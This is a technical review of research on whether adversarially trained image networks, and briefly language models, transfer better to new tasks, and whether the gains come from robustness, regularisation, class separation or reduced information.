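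It is still unclear whether they also transfer better than their own standard versions. The same study transferred XCiT-S12 to two datasets of ordinary photographs, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The robust version scored 87.6% on Caltech-101 and 82.9% on Flowers, compared with 90.4% and 91.7% for the standard version. However, the robust version was also adversarially trained on the target datasets, which lowers clean accuracy by itself, so the loss can't be attributed to the pretraining. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) fine-tuned robust ConvNeXts and transformers on Flowers and CIFAR, but compared them only with other robust models.

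There is some reason to expect very mild adversarial training to help transformers transfer. *RobustART* (2021) mixed clean images with images perturbed by at most half a colour step in 255, which raised the clean ImageNet accuracy of transformers and lowered that of convolutional networks. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) also trained a transformer on both clean and perturbed images, and its ImageNet accuracy rose 1.12 points to 83.76%. Neither result measures transfer, but the ResNets transferred best to most full-size photographs at tiny radii, so a mildly robust transformer seems the best candidate for a gain on such targets.

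The one clear success outside images is in language models. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) added adversarial training to the pretraining of BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers that learn from unlabelled text before researchers adapt them to particular tasks. Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixel colours can, so the perturbations alter the numbers that represent words inside the model. The adversarially pretrained models did better on ordinary test sets and on deliberately difficult ones. Clean accuracy after transfer therefore improved, but the method was rather different from the one used for images, and the result is little evidence that image networks learn more general features.

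### Does the robustness itself survive?

The advantage often holds for image-text models. Under attacks of up to 2/255, the original CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy falls to 0.0%, while FARE trained at 4/255 keeps 45.9%. ΔCLIP does much better on some datasets even under attacks of up to 4/255, reaching 88.0% on Cars and 78.6% on Pets, but its accuracy on EuroSAT is only 5.0%, which is worse than guessing.

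Kowalczuk and colleagues got a far worse result with their robust transformer. They tried two attacks, both with a radius of 8/255. The first changes the network's features as much as possible, without regard to the task, and the robust network still got 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The second targets the final prediction, and it reduced accuracy to 2% on CIFAR-10, 3% on CIFAR-100 and 23% on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet. Features that are robust in general may therefore fail when a new layer depends on a particular direction in them.

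The larger attack radius may explain part of the contrast with CLIP. The data's similarity to ImageNet seems to matter too. Nern and colleagues had already found that, under attack, a robust ImageNet network lost most of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 but kept nearly all of its accuracy on photographs of scenes.

Among networks without adversarial training, vulnerability to attack does seem to carry over predictably to new tasks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found a strong correlation between how much accuracy networks lose under attack on ImageNet and how much they lose under attack when used with a linear classifier trained for a new task. The self-supervised network MoCo v3, for instance, lost 54% of its accuracy on ImageNet and 56% after transfer.

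Researchers who want high robustness on the target task usually run adversarial training there as well. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) does this with a robust Swin-B, a transformer of about 88 million parameters. On Caltech-256, at a radius of 8/255, adversarially training only a new final layer gave 86.7% clean accuracy and 52.2% under attack, while retraining the whole network gave 77.9% and 50.1%. Keeping the pretrained features fixed therefore worked better, at least with the fast single-step attack used in that comparison. The experiment doesn't include a standard Swin-B, so it can't show whether robust pretraining raised or lowered clean accuracy.

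*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which also uses adversarial training on the target data, compares robust and standard pretrained networks. One of its six datasets consists of satellite images of land use. Robustly pretrained networks took the top three places when only the final layer was trained, or when the whole network was trained for five passes through the data. After 50 passes, the best robustly pretrained network ranked ninth out of 80 combinations of network and training loss.

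That looks like another early advantage that disappears with longer retraining, as in the data-size results of Utrera and colleagues. But the top three networks after 50 passes had the additional advantage of pretraining on versions of ImageNet with 12,000 or 22,000 classes, while the five robust networks had only the usual 1,000. The ranking also adds up accuracy on clean images and under four kinds of perturbation, so clean accuracy makes up only a fifth of the score, and a robust network could win without being better on clean images. The benchmark therefore offers almost no evidence on the 2020 claim.

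Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, studied robustness to common image corruptions such as noise, blur and snow. They took four of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s, adversarially trained at ℓ2 radii from 0.1 to 5, and retrained all their layers to detect objects in COCO and to label the pixels of ADE20k scenes. They conclude that adversarial training doesn't help robustness to these corruptions transfer to the new tasks.

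The results are mixed. On ImageNet, the network with the smallest radius was the most robust to damaged images. After transfer, it lost the largest share of its performance. The networks with larger radii lost less, but they started from lower scores on clean images, so they didn't necessarily do better in the end.

Yamada and Otani found that clean accuracy on both tasks fell as the radius increased. This fits the pattern for full-size photographs in the ResNet experiments. However, they used the same pretrained networks, and the comparison they describe is among robust networks, so their result isn't an independent test of the original claim.

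### Robust learning from examples in a prompt

In 2026, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* proved that robustness can carry over in a simple model. The model learns a new task from labelled examples in a prompt. These examples are clean, and the attack changes only the new input to be classified.

Every task has two classes, and its inputs have the form

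x = y·U·a

Here y is the label, +1 or −1, and a is a random vector from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The matrix U is a random rotation that differs from task to task, while μ and Σ stay the same. For each new task, the model has to work out the data's orientation from the examples.

The main assumptions are that the attack is smaller than the length of μ, so it can't cancel the signal completely, and that the network has enough layers. The number of layers needed depends on how many different variances Σ has along directions that carry some signal. The transformer is also "linear", meaning its attention step leaves out the softmax function. Under these conditions, a single adversarially pretrained model approaches the lowest possible error under attack on every task in this family, including tasks absent from pretraining. With suitable weights, the remaining gap shrinks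 in proportion to 1/N for N examples. A standard model can't approach this minimum error, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

The proof also shows that, with unlimited examples, the best classifier for clean inputs weights the directions by Σ⁻¹μ, while the best one under attack uses (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ. The τ term grows with the attack radius and reduces the weight of directions with little variance, so the model gives up some of the information in those directions that would help it classify clean inputs.

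Suppose two directions have means 1 and 0.2 and variances 1 and 0.01. The second direction has a weaker signal but much less noise, so the standard classifier gives it 20 times the weight of the first. At a radius of 0.54, τ is about 1, and the robust classifier gives the first direction 2.5 times the weight of the second.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 0.5% |
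| Robust | 86.0% | 69.2% |

The robust model is thus less accurate on clean inputs from new tasks, even with unlimited examples. The theorem is about the transfer of robustness, and its result for clean accuracy is the opposite of the result in the 2020 experiments. It also covers only tasks that are rotations of one another, a much smaller change than going from ImageNet to aircraft or tissue slides.

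*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) studies a separate problem, in which the attacker alters the examples in the prompt, and finds that adversarial training helps there too. Its tests use small transformers that fit linear relationships.

### Where the clean-accuracy advantage stands

| Setting | Is the robust model better on clean target data? |
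|---|---|
| ResNets trained on labelled ImageNet images | Confirmed mainly for small images and scarce target data; often reversed on full-size photographs at large radii |
| Language models with adversarial pretraining | Confirmed, with a different kind of perturbation |
| Self-supervised transformer made robust afterwards | Contradicted on all seven targets |
| CLIP made robust afterwards, zero-shot | Contradicted on nearly every dataset |
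| Image-text model robust from the start | Unclear, for lack of a standard twin; much worse on satellite images |
| Vision transformers and ConvNeXts trained with labels | No matched test with ordinary retraining |
| Satellite and medical images, with a newly trained classifier | No matched test of adversarial pretraining |

The most useful missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers could train standard and robust versions of the same transformer on labelled ImageNet images, using several perturbation radii for the robust versions and several random seeds for both. They could then retrain all the models, without adversarial training, on the twelve datasets used in 2020 and a few satellite and medical datasets.

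## Is the cause robustness itself, or regularisation?

Adversarial training makes a network robust, but it also limits what the network can learn. Xu and colleagues argue that transfer improves because of this limit, a form of regularisation, and not because of robustness. If they are right, simpler restrictions such as random noise or a penalty on large weights should also improve transfer, even in networks that are not robust.

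The experiments suggest that some of these methods improve transfer to small images. But the results don't explain the gains from adversarial training, because the theory guarantees less than it seems to and a network can score higher on the main measure by getting worse at its original task.

### A case in which robustness doesn't matter

Xu and colleagues begin with an artificial example in which the inputs for both tasks lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs, like dots on a sheet of paper in a room. A model's error on either task depends only on its outputs on the sheet, but an attacker can push an input slightly off the sheet, where the model's outputs could be anything. Two models could therefore agree everywhere on the sheet and transfer equally well, even though one is robust and the other fails under a tiny perturbation.

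This shows that good transfer doesn't logically require robustness or follow from it. It is less informative about real networks, where the same weights determine the outputs on and off the sheet, so training for one usually changes the other.

The same example is meant to show why regularisation helps. Xu and colleagues limit the average size of the model's output and prove that tightening the limit never increases the relative loss, which is the target loss minus the source loss. Suppose the right answer is always 10 on the source task and always 8 on the target task, and the loss is the distance from the right answer. (These numbers are invented.)

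| Limit on output | Model's output | Source loss | Target loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | −2 |

Tightening the limit from 10 to 8 helps on the target task. Tightening it further raises the target loss, but the relative loss stays at its best value, even for a model that always outputs zero. If the right answer on the target task were 12, every tightening would raise the target loss, and the relative loss would stay at 2.

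### What the bound guarantees

The general theorem covers fixed-feature transfer. Call the network without its last layer the feature extractor f, and let F be the set of all feature extractors that a training method could produce. The theorem then says:

target loss ≤ source loss + d(F)

Here the target loss is the lowest that any new final layer can reach with the trained f. The distance d(F) is the largest gap between source and target loss across all extractors in F, using the best final layer for each task. The proof is that the trained extractor belongs to F, so its gap can't be larger than the largest gap in F. Regularisation removes extractors from F, which can only lower d(F) or leave it unchanged.

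The ceiling on the target loss can fall without the loss itself falling. For example, if the source loss is 0.5 and d(F) falls from 2 to 1, the ceiling falls from 2.5 to 1.5, but a network with a target loss of 0.9 could stay at 0.9 or get worse. The source loss may also rise as F shrinks, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that good target performance needs both the source loss and d(F) to be small.

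They also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that for any source task there is some target task whose loss reaches the ceiling. But the target task in their proof has random labels, drawn with the same probabilities for every input, so no features can help and every extractor in F has the same target loss. In this case, the only one where the theory gives an exact answer, shrinking F through regularisation lowers d(F) only by raising the lowest source loss that the network can reach, and does not improve the target loss.

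A second version of the theorem allows for limited data. It adds terms that shrink with more examples or a less flexible network, so regularisation should matter most when data is scarce. That would fit the large gains Utrera and colleagues found with a few hundred target images. However, the bound is too loose to test this. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, one added term alone is 0.72 with 400 examples per task and still 0.06 with 50,000.

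### Is adversarial training a kind of regularisation?

Xu and colleagues connect adversarial training to their theory through the Jacobian, which measures how fast each output of a network changes with each input value. The networks they analyse are exactly linear within small regions of the input space. If all perturbations up to size ε stay inside one region, the largest change they can cause in the output is ε times the norm of the Jacobian. Penalising that change is then the same as penalising the Jacobian, and they prove that a stronger Jacobian penalty makes the set F smaller.

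A model with one input shows what the penalty does. Let the output be w·x, the error e = w·x − y, and the loss e². Adding random noise with mean zero and variance σ² to the input gives an average loss of

e² + σ²w²

while the worst perturbation of size ε gives a loss of

(|e| + ε|w|)²

Both add a cost for large w, so both push the model to respond less to small changes in x.

But responding less to small changes is more or less what robustness means. Within a linear region, regularisation and robustness are the same restriction, so the argument can't treat them as competing explanations there. The equivalence has limits. A perturbation at ε = 3 may well cross into other linear regions, although Xu and colleagues cite evidence that the equivalence holds approximately well beyond a single region. Their proof also applies to an objective that adds a penalty to the loss on the clean image, whereas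 adversarial training usually minimises only the loss on the perturbed image.

### Regularising networks without adversarial training

Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on ImageNet and transferred them to CIFAR-10, and did the same from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They kept the features fixed and trained a new final layer for 40 passes through the target data. Their robustness test used a weak attack, with a radius one twelfth of the ε = 3 in many of the earlier transfer experiments.

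Xu and colleagues first varied the size of the final layer's weights during pretraining, using two different methods. Larger weights were associated with higher relative transfer accuracy and lower robustness, with a correlation of about −0.9 between the two. They explain that a final layer with large weights needs only small features to produce the same output, which restricts the feature extractor but makes the whole network more sensitive to perturbations.

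That explanation is incomplete, because the new final layer can undo a change of scale. Dividing every feature by ten and multiplying the new weights by ten gives exactly the same predictions. Shrinking the features therefore adds no information about the target task, though it could affect how well 40 passes of training fit the new layer. The size of the final layer may also change the features in some other way.

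Xu and colleagues then regularised the feature extractor directly, either by penalising its Jacobian or by using weight decay, which penalises large weights. Both methods raised relative transfer accuracy, but robustness fell significantly at high strengths. Training on images with added Gaussian noise, or on images stored with fewer bits per colour, also raised relative transfer accuracy. Either change increased robustness in small amounts but reduced it in large amounts.

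Rotating or shifting the training images had no clear effect on transfer. The theory predicts this difference, since it treats a change to the images as regularisation only if the changes average out to zero, as random noise does and a shift in one direction does not. An explanation based on low resolution would also predict it. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are only 32 pixels wide, so they lack the faint detail that noise and coarse colours hide, whereas a rotated or shifted photograph keeps that detail. Xu and colleagues got a similar result by blurring the training images.

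### A score that rewards getting worse

All these results use relative transfer accuracy, which subtracts source accuracy and so can rise when a network gets worse at its source task. More invented numbers show how misleading that can be:

| Network | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Relative transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70 | 80 | 0 |
| A | 68 | 82 | +4 |
| B | 60 | 78 | +8 |
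| C | 40 | 65 | +15 |
| Random weights | 0.1 | 40 | +29.9 |

Only network A is a better starting point than the standard network, yet it has the smallest gain on this measure. The network with random weights has the largest gain because it has no source accuracy to subtract.

Xu and colleagues use the measure to reduce the influence of source accuracy, but subtraction does this correctly only if one point of source accuracy is worth one point of target accuracy. In the six-architecture test by Salman and colleagues, one point on ImageNet was associated with only 0.11 to 0.14 points on CIFAR-10. At that rate, subtraction overcorrects by a factor of seven to nine, though the rate may differ for fixed features because Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network.

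Relative transfer accuracy also distorts the comparison with robustness. Accuracy under attack counts only images that the network classifies correctly without the attack, so it tends to fall when source accuracy falls. If strong regularisation makes a network worse at ImageNet, its relative transfer accuracy rises and its measured robustness falls, even if its target accuracy stays the same. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness under strong Jacobian penalties and weight decay to lower source accuracy. Those two experiments are therefore poor evidence of a trade-off between robustness and transfer.

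The best support for the regularisation explanation is plain target accuracy. Most of the methods could beat the standard network on this measure, and some beat the adversarially trained one, so real gains don't require adversarial training. With the Jacobian penalty, target accuracy dropped at high strengths because the network had become too poor at the source task.

The gains from regularisation may still have a different cause from the gains of robust networks. Xu and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 as the target for networks trained on ImageNet because robustness helps most there, and SVHN images are just as small. Their results don't show whether noise or weight decay would also help on full-size photographs of cars and aircraft. They also compared several strengths of each method with a single standard baseline, which slightly favours the regularised networks.

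### Random noise and one-step attacks

For a more direct comparison, Utrera and colleagues trained two more ResNet-50s on ImageNet, one with random Gaussian noise and one with perturbations from a single attack step instead of the usual twenty. Both used the same nominal limit on perturbation size as their best robust network, an ℓ2 norm of 3. They then retrained the last three blocks on the same six target datasets as before.

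| Perturbation in training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | Baseline |
| Gaussian noise | 74.0 | Better than the baseline on all six targets |
| One attack step | 60.3 | Better than with noise |
| Twenty attack steps | 57.9 | Slightly better than with one step |

The noise result supports Xu and colleagues, since random perturbations improved transfer while lowering ImageNet accuracy by only two points. Attack steps produced larger gains, so Utrera and colleagues conclude that perturbations aimed at the network's weaknesses help more than random ones.

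However, noise and adversarial perturbations of the same size don't regularise a network equally. Random noise on 150,528 colour values with a standard deviation of 1 has an ℓ2 size of about 388. Reducing that to 3 means dividing the noise by about 129, which leaves a typical change of 2 colour steps in 255. In a linear model with n inputs, weights w and error e, noise of total size ε adds ε²‖w‖²/n to the squared loss, while an adversarial perturbation of that size turns the loss into (|e| + ε‖w‖)². The noise penalty is tiny by comparison because n is so large.

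The noise-trained network may therefore have gained less only because it got much weaker regularisation. A fairer comparison would use stronger noise, or an adversarial network trained on weaker perturbations so that it has the same 74% accuracy on ImageNet. The ResNet-50s of Salman and colleagues suggest that such an adversarial network would need an ℓ2 radius between 0.05 and 1.

The one-step result is harder to interpret because Utrera and colleagues don't report how robust the one-step and twenty-step networks are. If the one-step network were much less robust, its nearly equal transfer would suggest that full robustness isn't needed. But they cite earlier work in which extra attack steps improved robustness only slightly. All six target datasets also contained small images, so both results could reflect less reliance on fine detail.

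### Do well-separated classes hurt transfer?

"Regularisation" covers many methods, and some of them make fixed-feature transfer worse, as Kornblith and colleagues found in their comparison of 16 networks. A follow-up by Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, offers a reason. They trained ResNet-50 with nine loss functions or regularisers, eight times each, and measured how tightly the last-layer features of each ImageNet class cluster together:

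class separation = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance between any two images)

A value of 1 means that all images of a class have features pointing in the same direction. The table gives five of the nine versions. The last column is an average over eight target datasets.

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | CIFAR-10, fixed features | Cars, fixed features | Average, whole network retrained |
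|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (the usual choice) | 77.0 | 0.35 | 92.4 | 60.3 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 91.6 | 54.8 | 86.3 |
| Extra penalty on final-layer weights | 77.7 | 0.57 | 91.0 | 50.3 | 86.4 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 89.9 | 36.7 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 82.2 | 15.3 | 85.6 |

Across the loss functions, the rank correlation between class separation and average fixed-feature accuracy was −0.93. When a network maps every car in an ImageNet class to nearly the same point, a new final layer can't recover the differences between those cars. The loss functions mainly affected the last few layers. Retraining the whole network changes those layers a lot, so the accuracies in the last column barely differ between loss functions.

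The extra penalty on the final layer resembles the first experiment of Xu and colleagues. Both groups found that a stronger penalty there makes features transfer worse, but class separation explains this without relying on the size of the features. The location of the regularisation also matters, since Xu and colleagues report that penalties on the feature extractor can help transfer.

Robust networks could benefit from the same effect in reverse. If adversarial training keeps images of the same class further apart, it would lower ImageNet accuracy, improve fixed-feature transfer and make much less difference when the whole network is retrained. Salman and colleagues found roughly this pattern on CIFAR. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues produced a similar trade-off without adversarial training. Lowering one setting of the cosine softmax loss from 0.05 to 0.01 reduced ImageNet accuracy from 77.6%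 to 74.9% but raised fixed-feature accuracy on Cars from 38.6% to 62.9%.

Class separation explains the results on individual datasets less well. Switching from softmax to cosine softmax lowers accuracy by 23.6 points on Cars, 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and less than one on Pets, where 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. If robust networks transferred better because their classes are less separated, they should gain most on Cars and least on Pets and CIFAR-10. Instead, the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 gains a lot on CIFAR-10 and loses accuracy on Cars and Pets. Class separation might still explain the small gains on Cars and Aircraft at moderate radii, which low resolution can't explain.

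There is some direct evidence that adversarial training reduces class separation. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained standard and robust networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten ImageNet classes. In both kinds of network, the features of each class gathered around a single point, but less tightly in the robust ones. The features were much more spread out under TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that combines the loss on the clean image with a penalty for changing the prediction when the image is perturbed.

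Su and colleagues didn't test transfer. They also trained for 400 passes, until their networks fitted the training images perfectly, which makes those networks very different from a robust ImageNet network with 58% test accuracy. Still, their result suggests a test. If class separation matters for transfer, TRADES should produce better fixed features than ordinary adversarial training at the same ImageNet accuracy. No study seems to have measured both class separation and transfer in the same robust ImageNet networks.

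### Do robust networks learn more varied features?

A network with a wider variety of features is more likely to have some that suit a new task. In *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better*, Nayman, Golbert and colleagues (2022) measured this variety from the weights alone. For one of their two measures, they grouped filters with similar weights and counted the groups relative to the number of filters. They multiplied the result by ImageNet accuracy and compared this score with how well 40 networks transferred. Some of the networks were pretrained with labels, some without, and some in both ways.

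The score's rank correlation with transfer was 0.89 for fixed features and 0.93 for retrained networks, clearly higher than for ImageNet accuracy alone. The score also predicted transfer better than class separation did. One ResNet-50, pretrained first without labels and then with them, reached 77.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.7% for the standard version, but with fixed features it did better on Aircraft (53.8% to 46.4%) and Food (74.8% to 70.0%).

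This fits poorly with the idea that transfer improves because training restricts the network. Nayman and colleagues point out that diversity favours complex models, while standard regularisation limits complexity. They also warn that some changes to the weights would raise their measures without changing how the network behaves.

Their comparison doesn't seem to include adversarially trained networks, but a related measurement suggests that robust features are less varied. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) compares a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at ε = 3 and tests how many last-layer neurons a classifier can do without. On every dataset tested, the robust network could lose far more of its neurons and stay close to its full accuracy, so its neurons apparently share more information with one another. The test measures redundancy among neurons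 rather than similarity among filters, and it covers only one pair of networks, but it gives no reason to think that robust networks transfer better because their features are more diverse.

### Comparing networks with equal ImageNet accuracy

The two explanations make different predictions about networks that are equally accurate on ImageNet but not equally robust. To test them, researchers could train ResNet-50s at several perturbation radii, with a few random seeds for each. For every robust network, they would train others with noise, weight decay or a Jacobian penalty instead of adversarial perturbations, adjusting the strength until the ImageNet accuracies match. Relative and plain transfer accuracy would then rank the matched networks in the same order. Researchers would need to fit each network's final layer carefully and use the twelve target datasets at full size.

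If the regularised networks transferred as well as the robust ones while remaining easy to fool, robustness would be unnecessary for better transfer. If the robust networks transferred better at equal ImageNet accuracy, ordinary regularisation wouldn't fully explain their advantage. Measuring class separation in every network would show whether class separation predicts transfer differences better than robustness does.

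The Jacobian penalty may not separate regularisation from robustness, because a penalty strong enough to lower ImageNet accuracy by 13 points could also make a network substantially robust. Noise and weight decay are therefore more informative controls. Cars and Aircraft are more useful targets than CIFAR, because robust networks have made modest gains on them at full resolution, while almost anything that discourages a network from using fine detail might help on CIFAR.

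## What changes in a network's features when it is trained robustly?

Adversarial training removes or weakens some of the features a standard network uses and keeps much of the rest. There is little direct evidence that it adds features a standard network lacks. Theory and measurement fit this account better than the robust-features explanation, which says that the network replaces non-robust features with more general ones.

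### A model in which robust training drops the unclear tasks

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, prove that adversarial training can improve fixed-feature transfer in a simple linear model. The model has T source tasks, each with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input x is a list of p numbers:

x = η + y·B·a

Here η is random noise, and a is a short list of r numbers that differs from task to task. The matrix B maps those r numbers to the p inputs and is the same for every task, including the target. All the useful information therefore lies in r directions out of p. Once pretraining has found those directions, only the target task's own r numbers remain to be learned, which takes far fewer examples.

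For each source task, standard training computes m, the average of y·x over the n examples, and rescales it to length 1. Singular value decomposition, a matrix method, then finds the r directions that best summarise these vectors from all T tasks. When the input dimension p is large, the error in these directions is roughly proportional to √(p/(nT)), so it falls with more tasks or more examples.

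A perturbation of ℓ2 size ε can lower the output of a linear classifier with weights β by at most ε‖β‖. For each source task, adversarial training therefore maximises

β·m − ε‖β‖, with ‖β‖ ≤ 1

If m is longer than ε, the best β is the one that standard training finds. If m is shorter, the best β is zero and the task no longer contributes.

This is why adversarial training doesn't help when all source tasks are equally clear. It either keeps every task and gives the same answer as standard training, or drops every task and learns nothing. Deng and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error of any method in this general case, and the error of standard training is already within a factor of about √r of that limit.

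The result changes when some tasks have a stronger signal than others. Suppose there are 100 inputs, 100 examples per task and noise of variance 1, so that the noise in m has a length of about 1. (These numbers are invented.)

| Source task | Length of the signal | Angle between m and the true direction | β at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 1 | 45° | Zero |
| Clear | 10 | 6° | Same as in standard training |

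Standard training gives the clear and unclear answers equal weight, although the unclear one contains as much noise as signal. With adversarial training at ε = 5, the network learns only from the clear tasks, so it learns the shared directions more accurately. It therefore transfers better, even though it can only guess on the unclear source tasks. In the theorem, the upper bound on the error shrinks by a factor equal to the ratio of the clear signals to the unclear ones.

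With ℓ∞ perturbations, the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This sets an input's weight to zero if its average is smaller than ε, which helps when the signal is sparse. If only about s of the p inputs carry signal in each task, the noise from the others disappears, and s² replaces p in the error limit. For 150,528 inputs of which 10 matter, that term shrinks by a factor of about 39. The theorem also adds a logarithmic factor of about 12, so the guaranteed improvement is closer to threefold, ignoring constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

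### How far the linear model reaches

Both effects can occur without an adversary. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights is a standard form of regularisation. In the ℓ2 case, the gain depends on rescaling every m to length 1. Without that step, a clear task would automatically count for more than an unclear one, and standard training should improve by about as much. Deng and colleagues also compare two upper limits, which does not prove that standard training does worse.

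The theorem assumes that the clear tasks together cover all r directions, which excludes the case in which robust training makes transfer worse. If a direction matters only to unclear tasks, a robustly trained network never learns it and will do worse on a target task that needs it. This may be why strongly robust ImageNet networks lose the most accuracy on bird species and pet breeds.

ImageNet is also a single task with 1,000 classes, and the networks in the transfer experiments are not linear. One could treat each class as its own task, but nobody seems to have checked whether robust ImageNet networks learn their features mainly from the easy classes.

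Deng and colleagues repeated the transfer experiment with less source data. They trained ResNet-18 on a tenth of ImageNet, both in the standard way and adversarially at an ℓ2 radius of 1. They then added the other 90% of the images, with labels predicted by a standard network trained only on the first tenth. The table gives fixed-feature accuracy (%).

| Source data | Target | Standard | Robust | Gain |
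|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 73.0 | 82.8 | +9.8 |
| 10%, plus guessed labels for the rest | CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 87.8 | +9.0 |
| 10% of ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 51.0 | 62.6 | +11.6 |
| 10%, plus guessed labels for the rest | CIFAR-100 | 58.4 | 69.5 | +11.1 |

The advantage therefore doesn't depend on having all of ImageNet. But the results fit the theory poorly. In the linear model, robust training helps by reducing noise, so its benefit should shrink as source data grows. Ten times as many examples would cut both errors, and the difference between them, by a factor of about three. Here the gain hardly changes, and the best robust ResNet-18 of Salman and colleagues, trained on all of ImageNet with the true labels, gained even more on both targets.

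The comparison is rough because guessed labels contain mistakes and accuracy is not the loss the theorem covers. Still, noise from a small source dataset doesn't look like the main cause of the CIFAR gains.

Among the standard networks, which had no adversarial training, the one trained on mostly guessed labels transferred to CIFAR-10 better than the one trained on the true label for every image, so more accurate source labels don't always produce more useful features.

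### Less information, but easier to reconstruct

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, start from an apparent contradiction. Engstrom and colleagues had reconstructed recognisable images from a robust network's last-layer features, which suggests that the features keep nearly all the information in an image. But adversarial training should make a network discard detail, and robust networks do classify ImageNet images less accurately than standard ones.

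Terzi and colleagues measure information by how strongly the features respond to small changes in the input, a quantity called Fisher information. For a small perturbation of size ε, the largest change in the features is about

(ε²/2)·λ

where λ is the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Adversarial training pushes λ down, so robust features distinguish less well between images that are nearly the same.

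To resolve the contradiction, Terzi and colleagues distinguish the information present in the features from the information the network effectively uses. They define this effective information as what remains after adding random noise to the network's weights, with the most noise on the weights that matter least for the source task.

Suppose a feature equals a shape value (1 or 2) plus 0.001 times a colour value between 0 and 1. Anyone who has the exact number can recover both shape and colour, but noise of about 0.01 would hide the colour and not the shape. Similarly, it can be possible to reconstruct an image almost perfectly from a robust network's exact features even though the network's classifier relies on a much less detailed version of the image.

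Researchers reconstruct an image by starting from noise or an unrelated picture and changing it until its features match those of the target image. In a standard network, invisible changes can be enough to make the features match, so the result needn't look like the target. A robust network's features move far enough only when the changes are visible. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) gives an example in which the image made with a standard network looks almost the same as the starting picture, while the image made with a robust one contains the fins and texture of the target fish. Lower sensitivity should therefore produce better-looking reconstructions, so they don't show that robust features contain more information.

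This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain better transfer, since less effective information could just as easily make transfer worse. Terzi and colleagues suggest that robust training organises the features so that a linear classifier can use information that wasn't needed for the source task. They expect this to help most when the target task is very different from the source task, because a standard network's features already suit similar tasks.

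Their results with ResNet-50 mostly fit that prediction. The table gives accuracy (%) after training a new final classifier and adjusting the batch normalisation just before it. The robust networks were trained with an ℓ2 radius of 3 on ImageNet and 1 on CIFAR-100.

| Target | From ImageNet: standard | From ImageNet: robust | From CIFAR-100: standard | From CIFAR-100: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
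| SVHN (house numbers) | 50.5 | 76.9 | 55.6 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7 | 93.8 | 80.2 | 74.5 |
| MNIST (digits) | 93.9 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 95.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 86.4 | 90.1 | 76.1 | 84.9 |
| Flowers | 95.5 | 93.2 | | |
| Cars | 50.1 | 40.5 | | |
| Indoor scenes | 72.8 | 63.1 | | |
| Birds | 53.6 | 35.9 | | |
| Dogs | 88.4 | 66.3 | | |

The robust network does worst relative to the standard one on the dog pictures, which come from ImageNet itself. Terzi and colleagues also computed a distance between datasets and found that the robust network's lead grows with that distance.

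When the source is ImageNet, the distant targets also have small images, so the effects of distance and resolution are hard to separate. The CIFAR-100 columns help separate them because the source and all four targets have images of about the same size. The robust network gains 15 points on house numbers and loses almost 6 on CIFAR-10, so distance seems to matter even when resolution doesn't change.

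Two other results, both for transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, are harder to reconcile. Terzi and colleagues report 44.9% accuracy for their robust network and 35.8% for the standard one. Shafahi and colleagues found the opposite, with 41.6% for the robust network and 49.7% for the standard one. The studies used different architectures, norms and procedures for fitting the classifier, and neither explains why the results conflict.

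Terzi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is best for a general-purpose feature extractor when the target task isn't known in advance. Their results don't support so broad a rule, because the robust ImageNet network does worse than the standard one on all five photographic datasets at the bottom of the table, including by 18 points on birds.

### Missing features, or features at the wrong strength?

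Terzi and colleagues' most informative result on the exchange claim comes from retraining slightly more of the network. They kept the convolutional filters frozen but retrained every batch normalisation layer, which only rescales and shifts the filters' outputs. The table gives the robust network's lead, in points, when transferring from CIFAR-100.

| What they retrained | SVHN | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
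|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final classifier and the normalisation before it | +15.0 | +15.5 | +8.8 | −5.7 |
| Final classifier and all normalisation | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.6 | −2.1 |
| Whole network | +0.0 | +0.0 | +0.8 | −0.4 |

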